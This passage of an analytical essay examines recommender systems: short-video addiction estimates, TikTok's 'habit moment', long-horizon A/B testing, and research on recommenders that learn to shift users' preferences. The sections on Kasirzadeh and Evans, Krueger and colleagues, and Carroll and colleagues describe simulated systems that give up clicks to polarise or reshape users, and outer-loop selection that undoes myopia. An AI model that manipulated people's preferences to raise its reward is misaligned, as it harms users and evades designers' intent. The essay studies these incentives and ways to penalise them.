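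The model also predicts that the effect of limits should grow over the 12 weeks as the habit weakens, but it shrank slightly. People may have become less strict with themselves, or habits may respond differently to limits than to money. The 31% figure depends on the model's assumptions too, although most of the alternatives that Allcott and colleagues tried gave a higher share. The participants were adult volunteers during the first months of the pandemic, before short-video feeds had spread to most platforms.

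### Short videos, minute by minute

Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, looked for the same kind of build-up in the logs of short-video apps. They used data on 10,000 volunteers from one platform and 1,411 users of Kuaishou, and fitted an equation of the kind economists use for addiction:

utility = aC − ½bC² + wCT

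C is the time spent on the current video, on a logarithmic scale, and T is a discounted total of the time spent on earlier videos in the same session. The first two terms describe how a video's appeal starts and wears off. The third term is the important one because, if w is positive, watching more beforehand makes the current video more rewarding.

The estimate of w was positive in both datasets, which the researchers interpret as addiction. Utility rose for an average of 6.7 minutes on the first platform and 4.9 minutes on Kuaishou, then declined as users tired. Data from a shopping site showed almost no such rise. If this interpretation were right, past viewing would raise utility within minutes, and even a model with a session-length window would reward habit-forming content.

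There are several reasons to doubt that the study shows this. Logs don't record utility, so Xu and colleagues substituted the predicted chance of a click plus the fraction of the video that the user watched. This sum measures engagement, and it is equally high for someone who is delighted and someone who can't stop. T also resets to zero after any break of more than an hour, so the equation can't represent a habit that lasts from one day to the next. Even within a session, the discounting is so steep that each earlier video carries a tenth of the weight of the one after it, so the supposed stock of addiction reflects little more than a single video.

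Selection could also produce a positive w. Bored viewers leave, so the later minutes of a session come disproportionately from people who like the videos. Their higher scores would look like reinforcement even if no video had any effect on the next. The peak is weak evidence by itself, because an equation with a negative squared term will have one somewhere.

The study found that w was close to zero for people who had watched fewer than 100 videos and highest for those who had watched 100 to 200. This fits the idea that light and regular users respond differently, though the same selection could also explain it. Xu and colleagues also reordered sessions to make them more varied, and the peak moved from 6.7 minutes to about 2.3. They tested this on simulated users, using a simulation trained with the same equation, so the result is best read as a hypothesis to test on real people.

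### TikTok's "habit moment"

A platform can measure habit formation much better than outsiders can, and court documents suggest that TikTok has tried. Kentucky sued the company in October 2024 over the app's effects on minors, and faulty redactions let journalists read hidden parts of the complaint before a judge sealed it. According to the Associated Press article *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, TikTok used the term "habit moment" for the point at which a user has watched at least 260 videos in the first week of having an account. The figure came from internal presentations about raising retention.

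Press coverage often added that watching 260 videos takes less than 35 minutes. The state calculated that figure itself. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2024) notes that a TikTok video can be as short as 8 seconds, and 260 videos of that length last just under 35 minutes. At 30 seconds each, they would take 130 minutes, or about 19 minutes a day for a week. The complaint also goes further than the company's term, "habit moment", when it concludes that an average user is "likely to become addicted" in under 35 minutes. A clinical psychologist, writing in the Los Angeles Times, described the habit moment as the point where use becomes automatic. A count of videos can't establish that a user is addicted or that their use has become automatic.

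The documents show that TikTok was interested in more than the next swipe. The complaint lists the metrics that the company tracked for young users, including whether they kept coming back. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) quotes a message in which an employee said the goal was to "contribute to DAU and retention". TikTok's handling of a screen-time prompt for teenagers also suggests this wider interest. In a test, the prompt reduced their average use from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day. The Associated Press reports that TikTok had planned to "revisit the design" if the drop exceeded 10%. A prompt might therefore have failed the company's test because it worked well.

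TikTok replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. State AG Report's *TikTok Can't Scroll Past Kentucky's Lawsuit* reports that a state court has since refused to dismiss the case, but that ruling only lets the claims proceed.

Taken at face value, the 260-video threshold means that a week of data was enough for TikTok to identify users who were likely to stay. An ordinary A/B test would then run long enough to detect signs of habit. But the videos may not have caused the habit, because people who watch 260 videos in their first week may be people who were going to love the app anyway, or who had a lot of free time that month. To find out, TikTok would have to randomly vary how many videos new users see, or which ones, and check who was still opening the app months later. Neither the Associated Press nor Allyn and colleagues mention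 such an experiment.

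## Whether a system gains by changing its users

Besides creating habits, a feed can cause a preference shift, a change in what a user wants that results from what the system showed them. Someone who joined for the recipes may, after a year of recommendations, mostly want to read about politics. Critics often call this manipulation, a word that can cover three different claims. The weakest is that the system changes users as a side effect of showing them things. A stronger claim is that changing users raises the system's score on its objective. The strongest is that training has already led the system to make some recommendations because of how they will change the user.

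A recommender can change its users without gaining from it. A feed might turn people into keen gardeners, for example, even though gardeners click no more than anyone else. An objective might also reward a change in users that the software never learns to produce. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if the behaviour would improve performance, "revealed" if the learner would learn it given enough capacity and training, and "pursued" if the learner actually behaves that way.

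*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines a test for the strongest claim, that a system exploits its influence on users' preferences. The test compares the trained system with one that had the same training in a hypothetical world where recommendations didn't affect users' later preferences. If the two would ever recommend different things, the real system is exploiting its influence. Researchers can run this comparison with simulated users, but not with real ones.

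### Russell's argument and a simpler one

The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the strongest claim in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Of an algorithm that maximises clicks, he writes: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." In an online discussion, zdgroff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, quoted the passage and asked what supported it. The argument has five premises, the fourth of which Russell leaves implicit:

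1. The algorithm's objective is to get clicks.
2. Some people are easier to get clicks from, because their clicks are easier to predict.
3. People with extreme political views are among them.
4. What a feed shows people can move them towards such views.
5. The algorithm can learn this and choose its recommendations accordingly.

Russell concludes that the algorithm learns to make people more extreme. He treats this as having already happened and counts the resurgence of fascism among its consequences.

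Premise 2 needs a small repair, because a user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable and worth nothing to the platform. The platform benefits from a user who clicks very often on some identifiable kind of content. Premise 3 is an empirical claim, and the passage includes no figures for it. The more important problem is that Premise 1 doesn't specify whether the objective counts only the next click or adds up clicks over time. The argument works only if it adds up clicks over time, because otherwise any change in the user comes too late to be rewarded.

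zdgroff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes, but doubted that current ones do. Changing people is hard, so the gain from making them more predictable should be small compared with random noise and with the gain from showing people what they already like. zdgroff also distinguished preferences from information. If a feed introduces someone to a YouTube channel and they watch the rest of its videos, their later clicks go up, but they may have had a taste for such videos all along.

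Another participant, reallyeli, offered a simpler explanation. People click on extreme political content, so a system that maximises clicks shows it to them. Some of them become more extreme as a result and click on more of it. This explanation doesn't need premise 5, and it works even if the system is myopic. Both explanations predict plenty of extreme content in the feed, users whose views become more extreme, and rising clicks, so we can't tell from these observations which one is right.

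The explanations predict different choices when a post gets fewer clicks now but makes people easier to please later. reallyeli suggested having the algorithm choose between a post like this and one with more immediate appeal. If extreme views are only a by-product, the algorithm will choose the second post, but if Russell is right, a capable algorithm will sometimes choose the first.

### What a long horizon adds

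A numerical example shows when giving up a click pays. Suppose a user clicks on post A 30% of the time and on post B 10% of the time. Seeing B once makes the user more partisan, which raises the chance of a click on every later post like A to 33%. Showing B therefore costs 0.20 expected clicks now and gains 0.03 on each later recommendation. With a discount factor of γ, the gains add up to

0.03 × (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 0.03γ/(1 − γ)

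A myopic system has γ = 0, so it gives the future gain no weight and shows A. With γ = 0.8, the gain is 0.12, which is still less than the loss from showing B. With γ = 0.9, the gain is 0.27, and B becomes the better choice. The better choice changes from A to B at γ ≈ 0.87, an effective horizon of just under eight recommendations.

A system can benefit from changing a user's interests even if it doesn't represent them. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. Their logs are identical, so the system can't distinguish their interests. It can still learn that one sequence of posts leads to more clicks than another, even if the cause is a change in interests that it doesn't record.

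But a far-sighted system might choose B for reasons other than manipulation. It might show an unpopular post to test whether the user likes it or, as in Mazoure and colleagues' shop, to let the user know what is available. To rule out these explanations, researchers would have to remove the effect on preferences, retrain the system, and see whether it still chooses B.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a system that could gain by changing its users. Their recommender used Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and served five simulated users ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. It made 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two types. Kasirzadeh and Evans added a rule, loosely based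 on studies of social media, that seeing the other side's articles makes users more likely to click on their own side's.

With the left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the run learning their leanings. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, though each such article lost it at least 0.3 expected clicks with the strongly left-wing user. It then gained clicks by recommending left-wing articles, which these users had become more likely to click on. It exploited polarisation in every user except the centrist.

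This shows that a standard algorithm can learn to give up clicks now to change users. However, each user was only a set of three probabilities, and the researchers built in the rule that made this strategy worthwhile. The users also could not reduce their use of the system. In the mathematical model in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), a passive user's opinion settles between their original opinion and that of the recommended content, while the opinion of a user who gradually uses the service less drifts back to where it started. If many real people react this way, a system gains less by changing them.

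In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) trained simulated recommenders with rewards designed to encourage manipulation, including polarisation. The study is evidence about deliberate misuse, and Sparr does not claim that anyone is doing this now.

A system with a long horizon can also gain by changing who its users are, even if nobody's tastes change. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025) gives an example with two equally large groups of users and two kinds of content. The first kind pleases one group 95% of the time and the other group 10% of the time. The second kind pleases them 79% and 81% of the time, respectively. A myopic system recommends the second kind, which pleases 80% of people on average. But if people leave after the first item they dislike, the second kind produces about 4.0 liked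 items per user, while the first produces 9.55, because the group that likes it stays much longer. The best long-horizon policy therefore recommends the first kind, losing nine in ten of the other group with its first recommendation and keeping users who are easier to satisfy.

### Selection among myopic learners

If a long horizon gives a system the incentive to change its users, one precaution is to keep the learner myopic, so that it optimises only immediate reward. Krueger and colleagues tested whether this works when an outer process selects among myopic learners, much as a platform's A/B tests select among versions of a ranking model.

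The study used population-based training, in which several learners train in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth, then randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner is trained to maximise only its immediate reward, and the selection forms an outer loop around this training.

In one of their tests, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The table shows its reward.

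| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting gives the learner half a point more now than cooperating, whatever it did last time, so a myopic learner should always defect. But cooperating raises the next reward by a full point, so a learner that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −0.5. Cooperating is like showing post B, since it lowers the current reward but raises a later one.

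Without selection, the learners almost always defected, as intended. With selection and a large population, they often cooperated. A large population is more likely to contain a learner that happens to cooperate and does well, and the procedure then copies that learner. Selecting more often also led to more cooperation.

Cooperation returned even when selection happened after every move, before any later reward could count. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happened because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated last time, and so is already getting the benefit when selection happens. A similar correlation led a Q-learning system with γ = 0 and no outer loop to cooperate 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Setting the discount factor to zero therefore doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour.

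Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender, a small neural network that learned to predict which article a simulated user would click on. Seeing an article made users more interested in its topic, and they used the service more or less depending on how much they liked the top article. The simulation therefore made some change in users inevitable, but selecting for accuracy among 20 of these networks made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. It also made interests change more overall and predictions become accurate sooner. At the same level of accuracy, selection went with larger shifts above 60% accuracy and smaller ones below it.

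"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" proposes a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner gives something up to change its users, another learner takes over those users and gets the benefit. In the prisoner's dilemma, context swapping reduced cooperation to near its original level, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and selection after every move. Context swapping didn't work well in the news recommender.

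On a real platform, context swapping would mean moving users between the versions in a test. This would rule out long holdouts, because their users have to stay with one version. Ordinary product testing is also a weaker form of selection than population-based training, which repeatedly copies the winning networks. These experiments can't show whether A/B tests select strongly enough to have the same effect.

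### Estimating and penalising preference shifts

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that designers forecast how a recommender would change users before they launch it. Logs don't record preferences, so the method infers them from choices. It assumes a known rule for how people choose from a list, in which they are more likely to pick items that better match their preferences. A neural network estimates a user's next preferences from their history. Training adjusts the network so that its estimates, combined with the choice rule, predict what users picked.

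To forecast the effect of a recommender that nobody has used yet, the software takes a user's history and has the recommender produce a list. It draws a simulated choice from that list, adds the choice to the history, and repeats the process. Many such runs show how a group's preferences would probably change.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. Each user's preferences were a direction on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. The users chose less randomly when their preferences were near 80 or 270 degrees, which made higher engagement possible there. They also tended to adopt preferences that suited what they expected to see. The table shows each recommender's engagement over a run, and how the same choices would have scored by two other standards.

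| How the choices are valued | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the user's current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| By the user's initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By the preferences the user would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the myopic one. It moved users' preferences far from where they started and concentrated them in one region. The items users ended up choosing were worth about nothing by their initial preferences.

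The penalty relies on a list of "safe shifts", changes in preference that the designer is willing to trust. Carroll and colleagues used two: no change at all, and the change that would happen under a recommender that picks items at random, which they treat as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. The penalised objective adds the three values in the table with equal weight. Suppose the feed has turned a jazz fan towards gossip. A gossip item might be worth 8 by the fan's current preferences, but only 1 and 2 by the preferences the fan would have under the two safe shifts, for a total of 11. A jazz item worth 5, 7 and 6 would total 18, so the penalised system would choose the jazz item.

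With the penalty, the long-horizon system kept users much closer to the trusted shifts. Engagement fell by 30%, to below that of even the unpenalised myopic system, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. The higher values in the other two rows are less impressive than they look, because the penalised objective directly rewards them.

A real platform would have to train and evaluate the system using estimated preferences. When Carroll and colleagues trained on their estimated model of users, the penalised system still did much better by the true preferences, with a total of 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalised system. The estimated model ranked the two systems correctly, but it gave the unpenalised system 7.17, more than twice the true figure. Carroll and colleagues also note that they designed the simulation so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, which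 may not happen in every real setting.

The choice of safe shifts also means that the objective can penalise changes that users are glad of. A person who comes to love opera through recommendations, for example, has moved away from both trusted standards. A random feed is also an odd model of life without a recommender, in which people would search for things or ask their friends. A platform can at least try such a feed on real people. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment with 8 million users of a TikTok-like app in India, in which random posts replaced the ranked feed. The study focuses on engagement with hateful content, and that engagement depends on what the feed offers as well as on what people want.

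### Myopia as a safeguard

The case for keeping systems myopic is that a myopic objective doesn't reward them for changing their users. It doesn't reward them for keeping users the same either, which Krueger and colleagues see as an advantage because people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments.

*Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), an earlier abstract on the approach in Carroll and colleagues' paper, argues that even myopic systems can cause systematic and undesirable shifts. In the later paper's simulation, the myopic recommender moved users in the same direction as the long-horizon one, but less far. *SimUSER* (2025) describes a similar side effect in 50 users simulated by language models. After a recommender showed them only action and horror films, they tended to rate those genres higher and very different ones lower,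 particularly after more than 20 pages of recommendations. This result shows how language models imitate people, who may behave differently.

Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender gave up immediate clicks in order to change its users. Myopia removes the incentive to do this, but it doesn't prevent side effects. A myopic system would still show extreme posts that get clicks, and it can still favour habit-forming content.

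A bigger weakness is that a platform with a myopic model is rarely myopic as a whole, because its A/B tests usually have a longer horizon. To be myopic throughout, a company would have to judge these tests by immediate reactions too, and it would then keep the clickbait that longer tests help to catch. Myopia would protect users from one kind of manipulation but make some recommendations worse.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) proposes keeping the long horizon but not counting rewards that come from changing the user's preferences. In the example of posts A and B, the extra 0.03 clicks on each later recommendation wouldn't count, so showing B would bring no benefit. Designers would need a causal model to work out which later clicks came from changed preferences, and the system could still change users by accident.

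*Constructive Alignment* (2026) would limit the influence itself. It would cap both how far a system may shift preferences in a single step and the total shift, each relative to a baseline. The caps would apply whether the shift was a side effect or the result of a learned strategy. But applying them would require measuring preferences and choosing the baseline, which are also the main difficulties with Carroll and colleagues' penalty.

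### Evidence from real users

Kasirzadeh and Evans, Krueger and colleagues, and Carroll and colleagues all used simulated users. Their results show that systems can learn to change users under certain conditions, but not whether any deployed system has done so. Recent experiments on real users are mostly relevant to the weakest claim, that feeds change people as a side effect.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a campaign on a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. For a week in 2022, the platform promoted short videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. For a randomly chosen 10% of users, it raised the videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until one appeared in the user's feed. During the campaign, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. Use remained higher for several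 weeks after the boost ended.

Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the recommender had previously shown some users little celebrity content, so it had little evidence of whether they would like it. Their reactions to the sleep videos supplied this evidence, and the system began to recommend more related content. In this account, the system learned more about the users' tastes, which stayed the same.

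The explanation is plausible, but it requires one short video to have a large effect. About 18% of the boosted group received a sleep video, compared with 2% of the control group. If the reported increases are averages over everyone in the boosted group, the people who saw a video because of the boost must have increased their use by about six times the reported number of minutes.

The same logs would fit two other explanations. Users may have discovered that they already liked celebrity videos, or they may have acquired the taste from seeing more of them. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that exposure can reveal people's preferences or bias their beliefs about them, depending on how varied it is. Someone who tries things separately can learn what they think of each one, but if the same things always come together, it is harder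 to tell which of them they like.

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports an experiment on more than 8.5 million Netflix subscribers. One group kept a frozen version of the recommender, while the other received every improvement Netflix introduced over 60 days. The improvements increased engagement and shifted recommendations towards moderately popular titles. The paper attributes this to better matching, since the newer system needed less data to predict who would like a title. As with the sleep videos, people's viewing could change without any change in their preferences.

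zdgroff's forum post led to a proposal for telling these apart: let one group use a recommender while another doesn't, then put both in the same environment and compare how predictable they are. At Netflix, this would mean giving both groups the same recommendations after the 60 days. If their choices still differed, the earlier recommendations would have changed the people themselves, although the difference could reflect what they had learned about the catalogue as well as what they had come to want. As reallyeli pointed out, even a clear difference wouldn't show that the algorithm had made its recommendations in order to produce it.

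## Why platforms want longer horizons

The usual case for looking beyond predicted clicks and week-long tests has three premises. First, a platform's value depends mostly on use and revenue that arrive long after any one recommendation. Second, short-run metrics sometimes rise when later use is going to fall. Third, even when both move in the same direction, the short-run change can be a very poor guide to the size of the later one. Platform staff have documented all three to some extent. The argument that competition and the way a firm earns its money also favour longer horizons rests mainly on economic reasoning.

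### Engagement as a means to retention

Suppose each user brings in $5 a month, and 5% of users leave for good each month. A user then stays for 20 months on average and brings in $100. Only about 14% of that arrives in the first three months, so even an A/B test that long ends before most of the money comes in.

Insiders describe engagement as a means to long-run retention, which is what executives care about most. Executives usually track retention through daily active users (DAU), and would generally give up a lot of engagement to raise it. They would also accept a substantial short-term loss of DAU if they were confident of a long-term gain. Teams often have short-term engagement targets, but mainly because engagement is easier to measure. In 2023, the number of active users was the only non-financial figure that most listed platforms reported to investors each quarter.

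Engagement has some value of its own. When one user comments on another's post, the poster has more reason to come back. An ordinary experiment doesn't measure this benefit if it tracks only the commenter's retention, so platforms sometimes accept slightly lower measured retention in exchange for more comments.

This account is hard to check from outside because most ranking changes move engagement and retention in the same direction. A platform that optimised only for clicks would launch many of the same changes as one that optimised only for next year's daily active users.

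*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) is a write-up of a workshop of 18 people from industry and academia. It distinguishes four senses in which a platform can "maximise" something.

| Level | Typical metric | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | DAU, revenue | Ongoing |
| Team goal | Difference in DAU or impressions from a holdout | 6 to 12 months |
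| Launch decision | Difference in clicks or impressions in a test | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Ranking formula | Predicted chance of a click | One showing of one item |

The different time horizons in the middle two rows create pressure inside the company. A team launches changes based on a week or two of data, but its managers may judge it by how those changes together perform against a holdout after six months or a year. If the early gains fade, the team misses its goal. It therefore has its own reason to want launch metrics that predict the later comparison, whatever the executives think about the distant future.

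Participants at the 2026 workshop agreed that platforms put long-term business outcomes first, but most of them work at the platforms and may like to think of their employers as far-sighted. The long tests that platforms pay for are stronger evidence. Sigerson and colleagues count at least seven platforms, including Google, Facebook, Pinterest and Airbnb, that have tested a single feature for three months or more. A company that cared only about this week's clicks would have no reason to run tests that long.

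A platform that cares about later use doesn't necessarily need a longer horizon. If first-week results reliably predicted use over the next two years, a platform that cared only about those two years could still test for a week.

### Changes whose effects reverse

A sign reversal occurs when a change raises a metric in the short run but lowers it in the long run, or vice versa. Cunningham et al. and Sigerson et al. collected the best-known public cases in which short-run results misled a platform.

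| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent fewer notifications | Use fell | Use was above the control group's after a year |
| Facebook removed quality terms from its ranking | Impressions rose about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity was lower after two years |
| YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos | Watch time fell 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time was above the holdout's after three months |
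| Bing deliberately worsened its search results | Users put more effort into refining their searches | Users came back less often |
| YouTube ranked by clicks and watch time instead of clicks alone | Clicks fell | Retention rose |

The notification case shows that a useful change can look harmful for months. Notifications prompt visits, so sending fewer immediately reduces visits. Facebook's data scientists suspected that people who were interrupted less would be happier with the app and would eventually open it more often unprompted. In a post quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), they describe continuing the experiment for a year to test this, during which use slowly recovered and then exceeded the control group's.

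Cutting notifications need not reduce engagement even in the short run, if a platform cuts the right ones. Instagram had been choosing notifications by the predicted chance of a click, which favours people who would have opened the app anyway. Meta (2022) reports that engineers switched to estimating how much difference each notification would make, and that Instagram then sent substantially fewer with no decline in engagement. Instagram avoided the problem by using a better short-run measure, without needing a year of data.

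The quality terms in Facebook's ranking formula raise or lower a post's score based on the type of post, regardless of who sees it. In the experiment, a random group of users got a feed ranked with fewer of these terms. The terms against clickbait and "ad farms" (sites that exist mainly to show advertisements) mattered most, which matches the earlier example of the clickbait headline.

The two-year figure is harder to interpret than the one-month figure, since Facebook will have changed much else about its feed in the meantime. It may also understate the damage. Most users still had the full set of quality terms, so publishers had little reason to produce more clickbait for the rest. If Facebook had removed the terms for everyone, the supply of clickbait would probably have grown.

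The initial loss of watch time reversed fastest when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, but an ordinary test could still have led YouTube to abandon the change. A 2019 survey of 13 organisations, which Sigerson and colleagues cite, found that most experiments run for two weeks or less. After two weeks, YouTube's engineers would probably have seen only lost watch time.

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug in Bing, Microsoft's search engine, that gave some users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% because people had to search again to find what they wanted, and revenue per user rose by more than 30% because the advertisements looked better next to bad results. Query share and revenue were two of the executives' main long-term goals, so the bug looked like a success by those measures.

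Kohavi and colleagues explain what went wrong by splitting up the number of queries:

queries per month = (users per month) × (sessions per user) × (queries per session)

Poor results raise the third factor. If it rises by 10%, the total still falls once sessions per user drop by more than about 9%, but that drop takes time. Bing therefore made sessions per user central to the criterion for its tests. The researchers inferred that users would eventually go elsewhere, and the deliberate experiment in the table supports this inference. Users worked harder at the same tasks, gradually lost confidence in Bing and returned less often.

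The most relevant case for recommenders is YouTube's 2012 switch from ranking videos by clicks to ranking them by watch time. Ranking by clicks rewards titles and thumbnails that get people to start a video, even if they give up after ten seconds. Watch time also gives credit for what happens after the click. The new formula's horizon was still short compared with a planning system's, because it extended only to the end of a viewing. Even so, YouTube reported that adding those few minutes raised retention over the long run.

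This case and the Bing one each compare an early metric with a different later one, so strictly speaking neither is a sign reversal. Clicks on YouTube may have stayed lower permanently. But a platform that judged the change by clicks would have rejected it, and for a firm that wants retention, that mistake is as harmful as one caused by a true sign reversal.

### Effects that grow or fade

Far more often, an effect keeps its sign but changes in size. This is especially common with retention. Participants in the 2026 workshop estimated that half of a ranking change's final effect on DAU appears in the first month. By the same exponential calculation as before, 28% would appear within two weeks and 88% within three months. In one YouTube experiment, engineers made home page recommendations more varied, and more users watched at least one video a day. The test ran for over four months, and the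 effect kept growing.

Advertising has similarly delayed effects. In a 21-month experiment, the internet radio service Pandora varied how many advertisements its listeners heard. Sigerson and colleagues report that the effects after one year could be more than double those after two months.

A change of that size can reverse a decision even if the individual effects keep the same sign. Suppose a radio service adds advertisements that raise revenue per hour by 4%. After two months, listening is down by 2.5%, so total revenue is up by about 1.4% and the change looks worthwhile. If the loss of listening doubles to 5% by the end of the year while revenue per hour stays 4% higher, total revenue is down by about 1.2% and the change no longer looks worthwhile.

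Effects can also shrink over time. Pinterest tested badges, the small marks on an app's icon that show something new is waiting. They raised daily active users by 7% at first, but the gain later fell to 2.5%. Badges still helped by that measure, but a team relying on early results could easily have chosen them over a slower improvement that would have helped more. Gains often fade this way as curiosity about a new feature wears off. The workshop's participants disagreed about how often this fading changes a decision, and one platform discards the first few days of data.

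These delays matter because part of the change seems to be in the users. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015) describes how Google's search-advertising team measured "ads blindness" and "sightedness", changes in how willing people are to interact with advertisements. The method uses A/A tests, in which both groups get the same version. If the groups previously saw different advertisements, any remaining gap in their behaviour comes from that earlier difference.

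Kohavi and colleagues found lasting effects of this kind at Bing without looking for them. After they switched off a 47-day experiment, sessions per user still differed between the two groups for about three weeks. When a bug gave another group a very bad experience, that group's behaviour had not fully recovered three months later. A test that stops measuring when the change ends misses these later effects, good or bad.

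### How often the short run misleads

The cases above are well known partly because they are surprising. Most participants in the 2026 workshop thought sign reversals were rare and the public literature exaggerates them because they make better stories.

The largest published check of forecasting longer-term effects from short-term data comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,098 test groups from 200 experiments on recommendation algorithms. For each group, it compares the effect measured over 63 days with a forecast of that effect from the first 14 days. The two led to the same launch decision about 95% of the time. The forecast would never have led Netflix to launch a change that had a significantly negative effect over the 63 days.

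The 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the changes had no statistically significant effect in either direction on the 63-day data. The changes that either test would have launched are a better measure of the forecast. Of the changes that the 14-day forecast would have launched, 79% also passed at 63 days, but the forecast would have launched only 65% of all those that passed at 63 days. Together with the 95% agreement, these figures imply that about one change in ten passed at 63 days, so a rule of never launching anything would have agreed with the longer test about 90% of the time.

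The comparison is also easier to pass than a true long-run test. The 63-day figure is an average over the whole period, so the first 14 days make up 22% of it. Sixty-three days would also have been too short to reveal some known reversals. Facebook's users took up to a year to make up for the missing notifications, and the group with fewer quality terms was still more active after a month. The Netflix study is good evidence that two-week results usually agree with two-month results, but it can't show that they would hold over two years.

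Kohavi and colleagues searched for an experiment in which a significant effect in one direction had become significant in the other, and found none. But they were looking only for reversals caused by people losing interest in a novelty or getting used to something unfamiliar. Sigerson and colleagues quote the finding without that limit, which makes Microsoft's evidence look broader than it is. The Bing bug, which is also in Kohavi's paper, involved neither cause.

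The paper also gives a good reason to be sceptical about apparent reversals. Early results are noisy, and a running average appears to have a trend as it settles. In a 21-day test of a change with no effect, the first day's result has a 67% chance of falling outside the range that should contain 95% of final results. An engineer who sees a poor first day and then a steady recovery may conclude that users are warming to the change, even if it has no effect. An experiment on hundreds of millions of people has less noise, but a reversal from −0.5% to slightly above zero still shouldn't be relied on without a margin of error, and Cunningham and colleagues give none for YouTube.

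Other biases work in the opposite direction. Teams usually end an experiment early if the results look very bad, so nobody learns whether they would have improved. Kohavi and colleagues recommended this practice, arguing that there is little value in extending a test that is significantly negative after a couple of weeks. Facebook's data scientists would have missed their finding about notifications if they had followed that advice. The public record may therefore exaggerate reversals among long experiments while missing those that would have occurred in experiments stopped early. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that systematic public evidence on how effects change over time is scarce.

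Even if reversals are rare, they are concentrated in a few areas. The workshop's participants saw them mainly in changes to content quality or relevance, in games that charge players so aggressively that they leave, and in pricing tests distorted by how far ahead customers book. Content quality and relevance are central to a feed's business. A team rewarded for clicks will keep proposing changes that happen to favour clickbait, and those changes will keep passing short tests. Because these mistakes all favour the same kind of content, they add up over a thousand launches instead of partly cancelling out as random mistakes would.

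But a platform can learn this lesson once. After one long experiment has shown that clickbait drives people away, engineers can add a clickbait penalty to the ranking formula and go back to testing for a week, while the ranking model remains myopic. Reversals are therefore a strong reason to run some long experiments, but a weaker reason to build recommenders that plan ahead. Changes in the size of effects are a broader reason for longer horizons, because they affect ordinary decisions about what to launch and how much to sacrifice for it. How well a platform can correct for these changes without waiting depends on how good its forecasts are.

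### Competition between recommenders

Competition seems likely to shorten horizons, because users who can leave at any moment won't wait for a better feed next month. It could also lengthen them, because a firm that learns what its users want can attract users from its rivals. In *How Does Competition Affect Exploration vs. Exploitation*, Cao, Ma and colleagues (2022) built a mathematical model in which both effects occur.

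In the model, a platform can show a user mainstream content, which everyone likes equally often, or one of two kinds of niche content. Each user prefers one kind, but the platform can learn which only by showing niche content and observing the reaction. In one of the paper's examples, a user likes mainstream content 70% of the time, their preferred niche 80% of the time, and the other niche 20% of the time.

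If the platform thinks there is a probability λ (lambda) that the user prefers the first niche, the chance that the user will like something from it is

0.8λ + 0.2(1 − λ) = 0.2 + 0.6λ

This exceeds 0.7 when λ is above 83%, so a myopic recommender shows niche content only when its confidence in the user's taste is above that level. A forward-looking recommender has a lower cutoff, because it can use what it learns for as long as the user stays.

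The size of the difference depends on the firm's patience, which the model represents as a discount rate. A higher discount rate means later rewards count for less, the opposite of the discount factor in reinforcement learning. The table applies the paper's formulas to firms with a discount rate of 1.

| User's discount rate | Cutoff for a monopoly | Cutoff for each of two competitors |
|---|---|---|
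| 1 | 64% | 64% |
| 3 | 64% | 73% |
| 10 | 64% | 78% |
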